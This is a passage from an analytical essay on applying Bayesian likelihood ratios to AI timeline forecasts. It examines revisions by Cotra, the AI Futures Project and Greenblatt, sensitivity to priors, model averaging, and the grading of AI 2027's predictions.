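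Tadepalli has a more basic objection to the forecasts for later milestones, such as Lifland and colleagues' current 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. METR's finding is about the automation of AI research, so it is not evidence against the delay that people with long timelines often expect afterwards, for example in collecting data from other fields.

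If the length of the delay is independent of the speed-up, the data can't be used to estimate it, just as growth figures can't be used to estimate the compute threshold. Filtering then moves both dates earlier by the same amount, so someone who expects a ten-year delay can accept the filter and still forecast the late 2030s.

The two stages of the AI Futures Model are related because the team assumed that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* shows the size of this effect by filtering runs by arrival date. It reports how quickly AI's impact on research speed doubles after full automation if only research taste improves. In 17% of all runs, the successive doublings shorten at least as sharply as in the project's earlier model, compared with 35% of runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The 35% is the probability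 of a sharp acceleration given early arrival, which is the numerator of a likelihood ratio. The denominator would be the share among late runs.

### Conditioning on the absence of AGI

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) conditions a model simple enough to solve without simulation. The milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. The model treats each year since the field of AI began in 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every trial so far has failed.

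The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for success on the next trial after *n* failures. For AGI this is far too optimistic at the start, because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. Davidson therefore replaced it with a family of rules:

probability of AGI next year = v / (v/p + n)

Here *p* is the probability of success on the first trial, and *v*, the number of "virtual successes", determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which *p* is 1/100. After 100 failures, the yearly probability falls to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10.

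With *v* at 1, the probability of 65 failures in a row, from 1956 to 2020, is easy to work out:

| First-trial probability | Probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Probability of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 60% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 1% |

The failures favour 1/300 over Laplace's 1/2 by 54 to 1, but favour 1/1,000 over 1/100 by only 1.6 to 1. Davidson therefore concluded that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low probability of AGI by 2036. Someone whose probability is very low must have expected, before any research had begun, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or must be using other evidence.

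The full report counts trials by calendar years, by growth in researcher-years and by growth in the compute of the largest systems. It gives each method a starting weight, multiplies that weight by the probability the method assigned to the failures so far, and averages the methods' forecasts using the updated weights. The hypothesis that AGI is impossible also gets a weight, which can only rise while AGI is absent because failure is certain if AGI is impossible. The central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

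A model like this can't provide a likelihood ratio for a benchmark score, because it doesn't represent what AI can do before AGI. Epoch AI lists this as a weakness and says the near-term probabilities were too high in 2022 because the model didn't account for how far existing systems were from AGI. The model can still provide a prior probability. A forecaster could start from 8% and apply a likelihood ratio of 3 from another model, which gives 21%.

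### Recalibration

A modeller who recalibrates resets the parameters to current data, runs the model again and discards the old forecast. Most published updates do this at least partly, and the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update is a clear example. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

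Resetting a parameter to match new measurements does not produce a likelihood ratio. That requires calculating how probable the measurements were in the old model's early runs and in its late runs. Resetting can also move the parameter to a value that had almost no probability in the old model.

Conditioning also gives a different answer from recalibration. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the doubling time is centred on 5.5 months, and equally precise new data give an estimate of 4 months. Conditioning moves the estimate to about 4.7 months, whereas recalibration moves it to 4. If the prior came from independent evidence, recalibration discards that evidence. But if the prior came from an earlier version of the same trend, recalibration is better, because the new trend line already includes the old measurements and averaging the two estimates would count those measurements twice. METR's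 revised trend line covered mostly the same AI systems as the old one, so resetting the doubling time was reasonable.

Lowering the required horizon is harder to classify. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, which is a reaction to evidence, but measuring models' horizons cannot establish what horizon an automated coder needs. Going from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so this judgement could account for up to a third of the change in his median.

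One argument in the same update does have the form of a likelihood. If nobody at the AI companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one will arrive by then, so the existence of researchers who do expect one must count slightly in favour. If the probability that such researchers exist is 99% under early arrival and 80% under late arrival (both numbers are invented), their existence favours early arrival by only about 1.2 to 1, while their absence would have favoured late arrival by 20 to 1.

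A team can recalibrate its model and still publish a likelihood ratio if it saves its old runs. Before resetting anything, it would count how many early and late runs had a doubling time near 4 months in April 2026.

### What published revisions imply

Applying the odds formula to published forecasts gives an implied likelihood ratio for each revision. Whether that ratio measures evidence depends on why the forecast changed.

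| Revision | Hypothesis | Before | After | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3.1 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superhuman coder before the old model's median date | 50% | 9% | 0.10 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.64 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Full automation of AI research before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.53 |
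| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research before 2029 | 15% | 26% | 2.0 |

Cotra calculated the ratio of 3 and attributed it to further thinking as well as new observations. The most important reason was the argument that AI that automates most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly produce the rest. Another was a nearly tenfold correction to the amount of computation a dollar bought in 2020. New data mattered less. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but that assumption already had a probability of 80% in the model, so confirming it completely could raise a forecast that depended on it by a quarter at most.

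Faster progress than expected can't fully explain the change in Cotra's forecast. The probability of transformative AI arriving by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, while arrival between 2036 and 2050 fell from 35% to 25%, and later arrival or none fell from 50% to 40%. Dividing each new probability by the old one gives ratios of 2.3, 0.7 and 0.8. If evidence alone caused the change, that evidence would have to be slightly less probable given arrival between 2036 and 2050 than given later arrival or none. Cotra's explanation relied on an assumption about the future rather than an observation. She argued that the boom in spending can't last, so the chance of arrival per year should drop once it ends.

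The December 2025 revision has the most extreme ratio and the least evidence behind it. The project's new model gave a superhuman coder a probability of only 9% by the date that had been the old model's median. Taken as evidence, that would be a ratio of 10 to 1 against early arrival. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the shift of three to five years mainly to better modelling, and breaks down the five-year version roughly as follows:

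| Cause | Delay (years) |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than predicted | 0.6 |
| Other parameter changes | 0.4 |
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | 1 |

Only the first row is clearly a response to observed progress, and it makes up about an eighth of the total. Even that share may be too high, because the row leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% reliability. The two-year item came partly from a bug and partly from the old model not accounting for diminishing returns in research. Correcting mistakes like these is a good reason to change a forecast, but it gives a forecaster with a different model no reason to update.

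Halstead's August 2026 revision resembles conditioning because it weighted the model's runs, but the weights came from his own judgment. The model gave a 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, mainly because of factors the model leaves out, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He then reweighted the runs to match his own distribution, so that the dates for later milestones would be consistent with it. Runs in which the automated coder arrived before 2030 got a weight of 60/70 ≈ 0.86, those in which it arrived from 2030 to 2034 about 1, and later ones about 2.

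These weights are based on an opinion about the arrival date, not on the probability of any data. The change is therefore not a likelihood ratio of 0.64, since it reflects Halstead's doubts about the model rather than an observation about AI. The method is legitimate for its purpose, and it does not change real likelihood ratios. All runs with arrival before 2030 receive the same weight, as do all those with arrival from 2035 onwards, so the share of each group in which a given benchmark result occurs stays the same.

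Greenblatt's August 2025 revision used no simulation, but it is closer to conditioning than most of the others. At the start of the year, he had thought that larger-scale reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress, such as a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the summer. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. He lowered his probability of full automation before 2029 from about 25% to 15%, an odds ratio of (0.15/0.85)/(0.25/0.75) ≈ 0.53. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

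The probability of arrival before 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, while the probability for 2029 to 2032 rose from 25% to 30% and for later years from 50% to 55%. The middle period had the largest proportional gain, which fits his reasons. The lack of a jump counted against the earliest dates, and steady growth on a fast trend made it less likely that progress would soon level off.

Even in a judgement like this, the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the original forecast. If Greenblatt had given fast progress a probability of 25%, and its absence lowered his forecast from 25% to 15%, its occurrence should have raised the forecast to 55%. The update is possible only if he gave fast progress a probability of at least about 12%, since below that the forecast after fast progress would have to exceed 100%. He had described fast progress as pretty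 plausible, so the update passes this test. A forecaster who makes the same cut because something they gave a 5% chance did not happen has made a mistake.

The downward update lasted about six months. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5, Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 had all exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and AI was completing some easily checked software projects that would take people months. According to Redwood Research, his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to perhaps 26%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.0. He gave 30% to a somewhat weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Comparing that 30% with the old 15% would raise the ratio to 2.4, but only because the milestones differ.

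Rounding also makes the ratio imprecise. If each of the two probabilities could be off by two percentage points, the ratio of 2.0 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.6. Greenblatt himself calls the guesses unstable.

Multiplying 0.53 by 2.0 gives about 1.06, so the two updates almost cancel. However, they are not independent evidence, because the first relied on a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 so far, and the second on one of roughly three and a half months for the whole year, which includes the same early systems. Anyone using Greenblatt's judgement as evidence should compare the forecast before both updates with the forecast after them, instead of counting each revision separately.

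## How the ratio changes with model structure and parameter ranges

A likelihood ratio derived from a timeline model depends on the model's parameter ranges and on how the parameters are connected. Published sensitivity analyses usually show how much the arrival date shifts when one of these changes, which is a poor guide to how much the likelihood ratio changes.

### Sensitive dates and sensitive ratios

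Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* shows how sensitive a model's median date can be to its inputs. It examines Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates how much training compute a language model needs to write scientific papers that a judge can't tell from a human scientist's. The interactive version had a median date of 2033 for transformative AI. Two of its inputs are very uncertain: how much slower people are than a perfect judge at spotting the AI, and how much text the AI must write without being caught. Requiring ten times as much text moved the median to 2057. Assuming that people are only two to five times slower than a perfect judge moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction had much smaller effects, because the model excludes thresholds that training runs have already passed.

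Both inputs affect only the compute threshold, not how fast compute grows next year, so the probability of a given growth figure stays the same within any one run. A higher threshold moves runs from the short-timeline group to the long-timeline group, which can change the ratio, but often only slightly.

A small model with illustrative inputs shows the difference. The gap to the threshold has a median of 8 orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by a median of 1.0 order of magnitude a year. Both are lognormal, with standard deviations on the natural-log scale of 0.5 for the gap and 0.2 for growth. Measured growth in a single year varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the same scale. A short timeline means arrival within 5 years, and a long one means arrival after more than 10.

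Suppose measured growth this year is exactly 1.3 orders of magnitude. The best estimate of the trend rises to 1.18, and the median time to arrival falls from 8 years to 6.8. The probability of short arrival rises from 19.1% to 27.8%, and that of long arrival falls from 33.9% to 22.3%. The likelihood ratio is therefore (27.8/22.3)/(19.1/33.9) ≈ 2.2.

| Change to the model | Median years to arrival, before the observation | Likelihood ratio, short to long |
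|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.2 |
| Median gap of 4 orders | 4 | 3.0 |
| Median gap of 16 orders | 16 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation of the gap halved | 8 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation of the gap doubled | 8 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation of growth halved | 8 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of growth doubled | 8 | 2.6 |
| Median growth of 1.3 orders a year | 6.2 | 1.0 |

Doubling the median gap delays arrival by eight years but lowers the ratio only from 2.2 to 1.9. Halving the uncertainty about the gap leaves the median date unchanged but nearly triples the ratio, because arrival then depends mostly on growth, which the forecaster observed. The last row changes both the median date and the ratio. A forecaster who already expected growth of 1.3 learns almost nothing from observing it.

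Similarly, in Kwa's model, the share of research tasks that AI could already do in January 2026 has only a modest effect on the median date. But uncertainty about that share cut the likelihood ratio between fast and slow automation from 7 to 1.5 in the earlier example with one year's uplift.

Some parameters change the likelihood ratio without changing the forecast date. If the milestone is a level of effective compute, the slope of a benchmark's S-curve doesn't affect when it arrives, but it does affect how strongly a result on that benchmark favours one predicted ECI score over another. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 172, ECI scores of 169 and 176 imply results of 35% and 70% if the slope is 0.21, but 44% and 58% if it is 0.08. If results scatter by 15 percentage points, a result that exactly matches the prediction for 176 favours that score by about 15 to 1 with the steeper slope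 and 1.5 to 1 with the shallower one.

Other parameters affect both the date and what a forecaster should expect to see soon. The Direct Approach relies on a scaling law that predicts loss from model size and training data. Convergence Analysis also tried a corrected version of this law in a separate version of the model. The correction moved the median date from 2054 to 2044 and cut the median compute requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the original constants predict a loss of 1.80 and the corrected ones 1.88. Someone could test these predictions by training such a model on similar text, but watching compute grow can't test a guess about human judges.

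### Why prior spread matters

If a hypothesis allows parameter values that predict many different results, each result gets only a little of the probability. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) describes this as an automatic Occam's razor that penalises models with overly wide priors or too many parameters.

For example, suppose a slow hypothesis predicts that the best ECI score will rise by 8 points in a year, with a standard deviation of 5. A fast hypothesis predicts a rise of 15 points, and its standard deviation depends on how uncertain its parameters are. These are the likelihood ratios in favour of the fast hypothesis:

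| Standard deviation under the fast hypothesis | Observed rise of 15 points | Observed rise of 22 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 21 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 18 |

If the fast hypothesis predicts a rise of 15 points but with a very wide range, observing a rise of 15 is hardly any evidence for it. A wide range helps when the result is surprising. If the rise is 22 points, a wide forecast centered on 15 will have given that result more probability than a narrow one.

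If a hypothesis has a wide enough prior, the Bayes factor will favour its rival even when the data fall at the centre of its prediction. Kass and Raftery call this Bartlett's paradox, after the statistician who described it in 1957. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Yao and Gelman (2020) compare a regression that has a slope with one that doesn't. Widening the prior for the slope from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 changes the Bayes factor about 100-fold but has almost no effect on the estimated slope. They think a physicist could usually set a sensible range to within a factor of ten, but warn that smaller errors add up in a model with many parameters. This could easily affect a timeline model with 33 parameters.

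The paradox is much less severe when a forecaster compares early and late runs of the same model. Both groups draw on the same ranges, so widening a range spreads out the predictions of both. In the small model, doubling the uncertainty about growth raised the ratio from 2.2 to 2.6, because early and late runs then differed more in growth. Even an extremely wide range for growth would leave the ratio at about 2. Uncertainty about the gap weakens the ratio by making growth a worse predictor of the arrival date.

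The paradox applies fully again when the forecaster compares models or uses the data to weight them. A model that made a precise prediction and happened to be right could then gain a lot of weight, even though its builders may just have been overconfident about their parameter ranges.

### Combining models

Suppose model A gives an observation a probability of 0.5 if arrival is short and 0.1 if it is long, a ratio of 5. Model B gives it 0.3 in both cases, a ratio of 1. As with pooled runs, the forecaster should average the probabilities within each hypothesis and divide afterwards. If A has a weight of 0.5 among the short cases and 0.2 among the long ones:

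- Short: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40
- Long: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26
- Likelihood ratio: 0.40/0.26 ≈ 1.5

The average of the two ratios is 3, which is twice as large. Averaging also gives a different answer if the ratios are inverted. The ratios of long to short are 0.2 and 1, and their average, 0.6, would favour short arrival by only 1.7 to 1.

A's weight differs between the groups because the models assign different probabilities to arrival dates. For example, the forecaster might trust the models equally, with A giving 40% to short arrival and 10% to long arrival, and B giving 40% to each. The two models then supply equal shares of the short cases, but B supplies four fifths of the long ones. A's low probability of 0.1 therefore has little effect on the long group, because A rarely predicts long arrival.

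The observation changes these weights too. A now accounts for 0.25/0.40 ≈ 63% of the short cases and 0.02/0.26 ≈ 8% of the long ones. The forecaster should use the new weights for the next observation.

This can go wrong over many observations. Yao and Gelman point out that Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true, so with enough data it puts all its weight on a single model. If A gives each monthly figure 1.2 times the probability that B does, the likelihood ratio favors A by about 80 to 1 after two years. But no timeline model is true, and A's advantage on monthly figures may have nothing to do with the part of the model that sets the arrival date. Yao and Gelman recommend stacking, which chooses the weights so that the mixture as a whole predicts well. For a timeline forecaster with only a few data points, it is probably sensible to keep a minimum weight on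 every model that still seems plausible.

### A sensitivity routine

*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that reporting guidelines for Bayesian work regularly ask for a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst recalculates the Bayes factor under a range of priors. It also warns that this can take a prohibitive amount of computation for complex models. A forecaster with saved runs can usually reweight them instead of running the model again. Each run's weight is the probability of its parameter values under the new range divided by their probability under the old one.

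A reasonable routine for timeline models has five steps:

1. Fix the observation, the milestone and the dates that define short and long.
2. Change one parameter at a time, first its central value and then its spread.
3. Change several parameters together.
4. Change the structure of the model.
5. Report the range of ratios, along with the assumptions that produce each end of it.

For the second step, Kass and Raftery suggest halving and doubling the spread of a prior, as in the table for the small model. In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa sets one parameter to each value in turn and draws all the others from their full ranges instead of fixing them at their medians. This is useful because it measures the parameter's average effect, including in runs where the other values are unusual.

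Changing one parameter at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. In METR's write-up of Kwa's model, β controls how quickly ideas get harder to find, and raising it to 0.9 moves the median date for 99% automation only to 2034. Slower automation alone moves the median to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes more than a 37-fold efficiency gain. Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

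The range of ratios also widens as more settings change together. In the small model, changing either standard deviation alone gives ratios from 1.4 to 6.0, and changing both gives 1.2 to 7.0. If the forecaster also halves the median gap in the most favourable case, the ratio jumps to over 1,000. That figure shouldn't be treated as overwhelming evidence, because long arrival had a probability of only 3% in that version and the observation pushed it far into the tail of a normal distribution, where the arithmetic is unreliable. It is therefore better to draw the altered settings at random and report the middle 80% or 90% of the ratios than to report the most extreme combination. The forecaster should also check that both groups had a reasonable probability before the observation.

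Changing a model's structure can reverse which hypothesis the evidence favours. In the small model, growth and the gap are independent. But if part of the uncertainty about growth comes from how researchers measure algorithmic efficiency, a measure that gives faster growth also gives a larger gap. With a correlation of 0.3 between the logarithms of growth and the gap, the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 0.8, so fast measured growth slightly favours *long* arrival. The median arrival time is 8 years in all three versions.

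The shapes of the distributions are also worth changing. Kwa uses triangular distributions, which give no probability to values outside a fixed range, so no run automates tasks faster than that range allows, and anything faster has to be treated as measurement error. An early version of *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) found that different distributions could fit the same reference data on glass fragments and still give substantially different likelihood ratios.

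*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) argues that an expert shouldn't give other people a single likelihood ratio to use. Bayesian decision theory justifies updating on one's own ratio, but not a juror adopting the expert's. The paper proposes setting out a "lattice of assumptions" and showing the range of ratios that each set of assumptions allows. The same applies to AI forecasting, where people other than the model's builder usually update on it too.

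The acceptable width of the range depends on what the forecaster wants to claim. Kass and Raftery describe a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention" and one between 3 and 20 as positive evidence. A range of 1.2 to 7.0 covers both descriptions, so it supports the claim that the observation favours short arrival but doesn't establish whether the evidence is strong enough to matter.

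### When models agree

Kwa concluded from his eight-parameter model that the results of the AI Futures Model, which has 33, are fairly robust to simplification.

This is good evidence that the dates don't depend on the extra detail. It is weaker evidence that the dates are right, because Kwa based his model on the larger one, took his parameter values from other timeline models and from asking around, and spent only about 15 hours on it.

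Models that predict similar dates can still imply different likelihood ratios. Kwa's model has no separate variable for research taste, so it gives no likelihood for the result of a test of taste. It also rules out the kind of accelerating growth that the AI Futures Model allows. The two models could therefore assign similar probabilities to an ordinary year but very different probabilities to a sudden doubling in the pace of progress.

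The question of independence arises more directly with the AI Futures Project's three anchors, which are time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. When all three gave similar dates for an automated coder, Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident. He stressed that he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head. As a fourth method, he pointed to the AI Futures Project's estimate that progress has run at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the true figure is 60%.

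The agreement counts for less if the methods share sources of error. Suppose each of three methods gives a date with a standard error of 3 years. If their errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a standard error of 1.7 years. If the errors share 80% of their variance, the standard error of the average is 2.8 years, only slightly better than that of one method alone.

Agreement between the methods is evidence that they share errors, though it can't settle the question. Three independent methods of that accuracy would all land within a year of one another only about 3% of the time, compared with about 14% if they share 80% of the variance, so close agreement favours shared errors by almost 5 to 1. The methods could also be independent but much more accurate than the forecaster thought. With standard errors of 1.3 years, they would also agree 14% of the time, so the agreement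 gives no reason to prefer this explanation to shared errors.

The three anchors probably share errors, because they use the same growth projection, each forecaster chose the inputs for all three, and some inputs are loose enough to fit almost any date. Someone who already expects 2028 could easily, without meaning to, choose a required horizon between one month and 100 years that gives 2028. The fourth method isn't independent either, since its measure of progress includes estimates of uplift.

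In a better test, a different person would choose the inputs for each anchor without seeing the others' work. If the dates still agreed, they would be linked only by the shared growth projection and any opinions the forecasters had picked up from one another.

The anchors are easier to combine because they produce similar dates. Each has nearly the same weight among short cases as among long ones, so the problem with models A and B mostly disappears. The ratios can still differ, as they did for the revenue figure in the earlier example.

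### Futures that no model contains

Kwa thinks any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". If he is right, most of the probability of later arrival comes from things the models leave out. The long group in a simulation then consists of runs whose parameters happen to produce slow progress, and these may look quite different from futures in which AI actually arrives late.

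The AI Futures Project's supplementary material used to imply that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. It now says the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A ratio from the project's model runs therefore compares early and late arrival without a deliberate slowdown, and anyone interested in the actual date has to account for a slowdown separately.

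The forecaster can treat the futures missing from the model as one more model, a catch-all, with its own weight under short arrival and under long arrival. For example, a benchmark result might have a probability of 0.6 under short arrival and 0.2 in the model's long-arrival runs. The catch-all makes up 60% of long arrival and, for simplicity, none of short arrival.

| The missing long futures | Probability of the result in them | Probability under long arrival overall | Likelihood ratio |
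|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the model is complete | – | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| A slowdown that has already begun | 0.1 | 0.14 | 4.3 |
| An unknown mixture | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| A slowdown that begins after the result | 0.6 | 0.44 | 1.4 |

A catch-all for futures the model leaves out usually moves the ratio towards 1, because a forecaster who doesn't know what those futures are like will give a good result a middling probability in them. But if a slowdown has already begun, a good result is less likely than in the model's long runs, and the ratio moves away from 1. A slowdown that governments impose in 2030 moves the ratio towards 1, because until then such a future looks just like one with early arrival, and good results in 2027 can't distinguish them.

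The catch-all changes extreme ratios the most. If the result had a probability of 0.001 in the model's long runs, the model alone would give a ratio of 600. With the catch-all included, the probability under late arrival is at least 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the ratio can't exceed 2.5. Any very large ratio from a timeline model depends on the claim that nothing outside the model could have produced the same result under late arrival.

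The hard part is choosing the probability of the development under the catch-all. A forecaster who has no idea can try the extremes. In the table's example, a probability of 0 gives a ratio of 7.5 and a probability of 1 gives about 0.9, so the evidence could point in either direction. If the catch-all made up only 20% of long arrival, the ratio would range from 1.7 to 3.8, and the evidence would point in the same direction throughout.

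Replacing part of the catch-all with something specific helps. Kokotajlo has suggested modelling new paradigms as a chance per year of changing the slope of the trend. If that chance were 5%, for example, the probability of at least one new paradigm in ten years would be 40%, but next year's results would have only a 5% chance of reflecting one. New paradigms therefore make the arrival date much more uncertain but barely affect next year's predictions. They affect the ratio much as a wider range for the gap does, which weakened the evidence from growth in the small model.

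Some of the catch-all will always remain. Yao and Gelman describe science as a series of models, each of which works until a problem forces a new one, and argue that nobody can write down the whole series in advance. For example, until August 2026 the AI Futures Model left out the time developers need to retrain their systems after improving the algorithms. Adding that step lowered its probability of very fast takeoffs, and the team said there might be similar things it hadn't thought of.

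Forecasters often allow for what a model leaves out by widening its distribution of arrival dates by hand. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland moved his 90th percentile for the automated coder from 2062 to 2085, and Kokotajlo left a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. These are sensible changes to the prior odds, but the likelihood ratio also depends on what would happen in 2027 if AI arrived in 2085. Someone who widens the tail and then applies the model's original ratio assumes that the added late futures would produce the same evidence as the late futures already in the model. If many of them involve a slowdown in the 2030s, that assumption makes good results in the 2020s look like stronger evidence for early arrival than they are.

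## Checking a model's past predictions before relying on its ratios

A forecaster can check whether the model's probabilities for nearer observations match what happens. This is a weaker test than directly checking the likelihood ratio between early and late arrival, which nobody can do because the milestone arrives only once and the ratio is useless by then. In the exam example, the forecaster put the probability of a pass at 37.5% overall, based on 60% under the short hypothesis and 30% under the long one. Someone who put it at 37.5% under both hypotheses would have made the same overall prediction and earned the same score, but with a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 2.

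A model can have a good record of past predictions and still give bad likelihood ratios. A bad record is a clearer warning, although the fault may be in the model's prior odds rather than its likelihoods.

### Scoring forecasts made in advance

The usual measure is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. Suppose one model gives events of some kind a 90% chance, another gives them 60%, and they happen 70% of the time. The first model's average score is −0.76 and the second's is −0.63. The first model scored slightly better when the event happened but much worse when it didn't.

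For an exact figure, such as a benchmark score, the forecaster takes the natural logarithm of the model's probability density at the observed value. If each forecast uses all the results before it, the difference between two models' total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them, so a difference of 1.6 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5 to 1.

A forecaster can also record where each result falls within the predicted distribution. About a tenth of results should fall below the 10th percentile and a tenth above the 90th. If many more do, the distributions are too narrow, and if results keep landing on one side of the median, the model is biased.

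These tests need a lot of results. Suppose four of ten results fall outside a model's 80% intervals. A well-calibrated model would do at least that badly 12% of the time, and the four misses favour 60% coverage over 80% coverage by only 2.8 to 1. Timeline models rarely have even ten independent results, because one fast year raises time horizons, the ECI and most benchmarks together. The arrival date itself provides only one result, and it comes late. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for the automated coder was April 2030, close to Lifland's median of January 2030, according to Lifland and colleagues. If nobody has built one by April 2030, that will favour Lifland's distribution by about 5 to 1, but forecasters need to choose between models now.

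Fitting a model to past data gives many more points to check than past forecasts do, but a good fit is weaker evidence because the builder chose the parameters, and often the shape of the curve, after seeing the data. titotal's two accelerating curves fit past horizons about equally well but gave completely different predictions for 2030. Holding back the latest year of data helps, but the builder still knows what happened that year. A forecast made before the data existed avoids this problem, so the biological anchors model's error about algorithmic progress is very informative.

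Past data can't test the important part of some models. Kwa thinks this is true of his model for METR, where the important part is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because AI automated very little research before 2025. For example, if AI did 5% of research tasks and α is 0.2, automation raised research output by about 1%. The model would have predicted nearly the same history without the feedback loop, so a good fit would show only that its growth rates were right.

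This kind of model had its first serious test in November 2026. METR's estimate implied a speed-up that the AI Futures Project's most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance. If a wider version of the model would have given it 15% (an invented number), the result favours the wider version by almost 4 to 1. That is a good reason to widen the model, but it is only one result, and METR's estimate is very uncertain.

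### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained enough specific numbers for its creators to grade it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared 15 quantitative predictions with what happened in 2025. It expressed the results as a pace of progress, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
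| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published curve | 1 | 0.66 |
| 80% time horizon, against a central run of the model | 1 | 1.04 |

The last two rows differ because the scenario's published curve contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The project preferred to average within categories first, which gave a pace of 58–66%, and settled on roughly 65%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The project rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central than capabilities. That choice is reasonable, but it lowered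 the overall figure by up to 26 percentage points.

The scenario's predictions of coding and research uplift were the least accurate. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of the predicted level. The project replied that this was arguably too harsh, because the scenario was published before METR's trial showed that AI slowed developers down, and so it started from too high a level of uplift. At the end of 2025, uplift was at about the level the project had originally assumed for the start of the year.

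In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, partly because they graded a different set of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 predictions about compute. They also left out the compute of the scenario's leading Chinese company because they lacked data. They said their biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI, though they wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure of it. In the scenario, China's government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of that.

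### From a pace to a date

The project uses the pace to move the scenario's later dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allows for slower growth in compute and staff, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. With the August figures, the 21 months become 30 at a pace of 70% and 23 at a pace of 90%.

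This is easy to do and uses far more evidence than a single benchmark. But it assumes that one number can describe progress in very different areas, that the pace will stay constant, and that the scenario is right about which developments lead to which others. AI progress could match all of the scenario's numbers for 2026 and then stall because AI systems fail to develop research taste.

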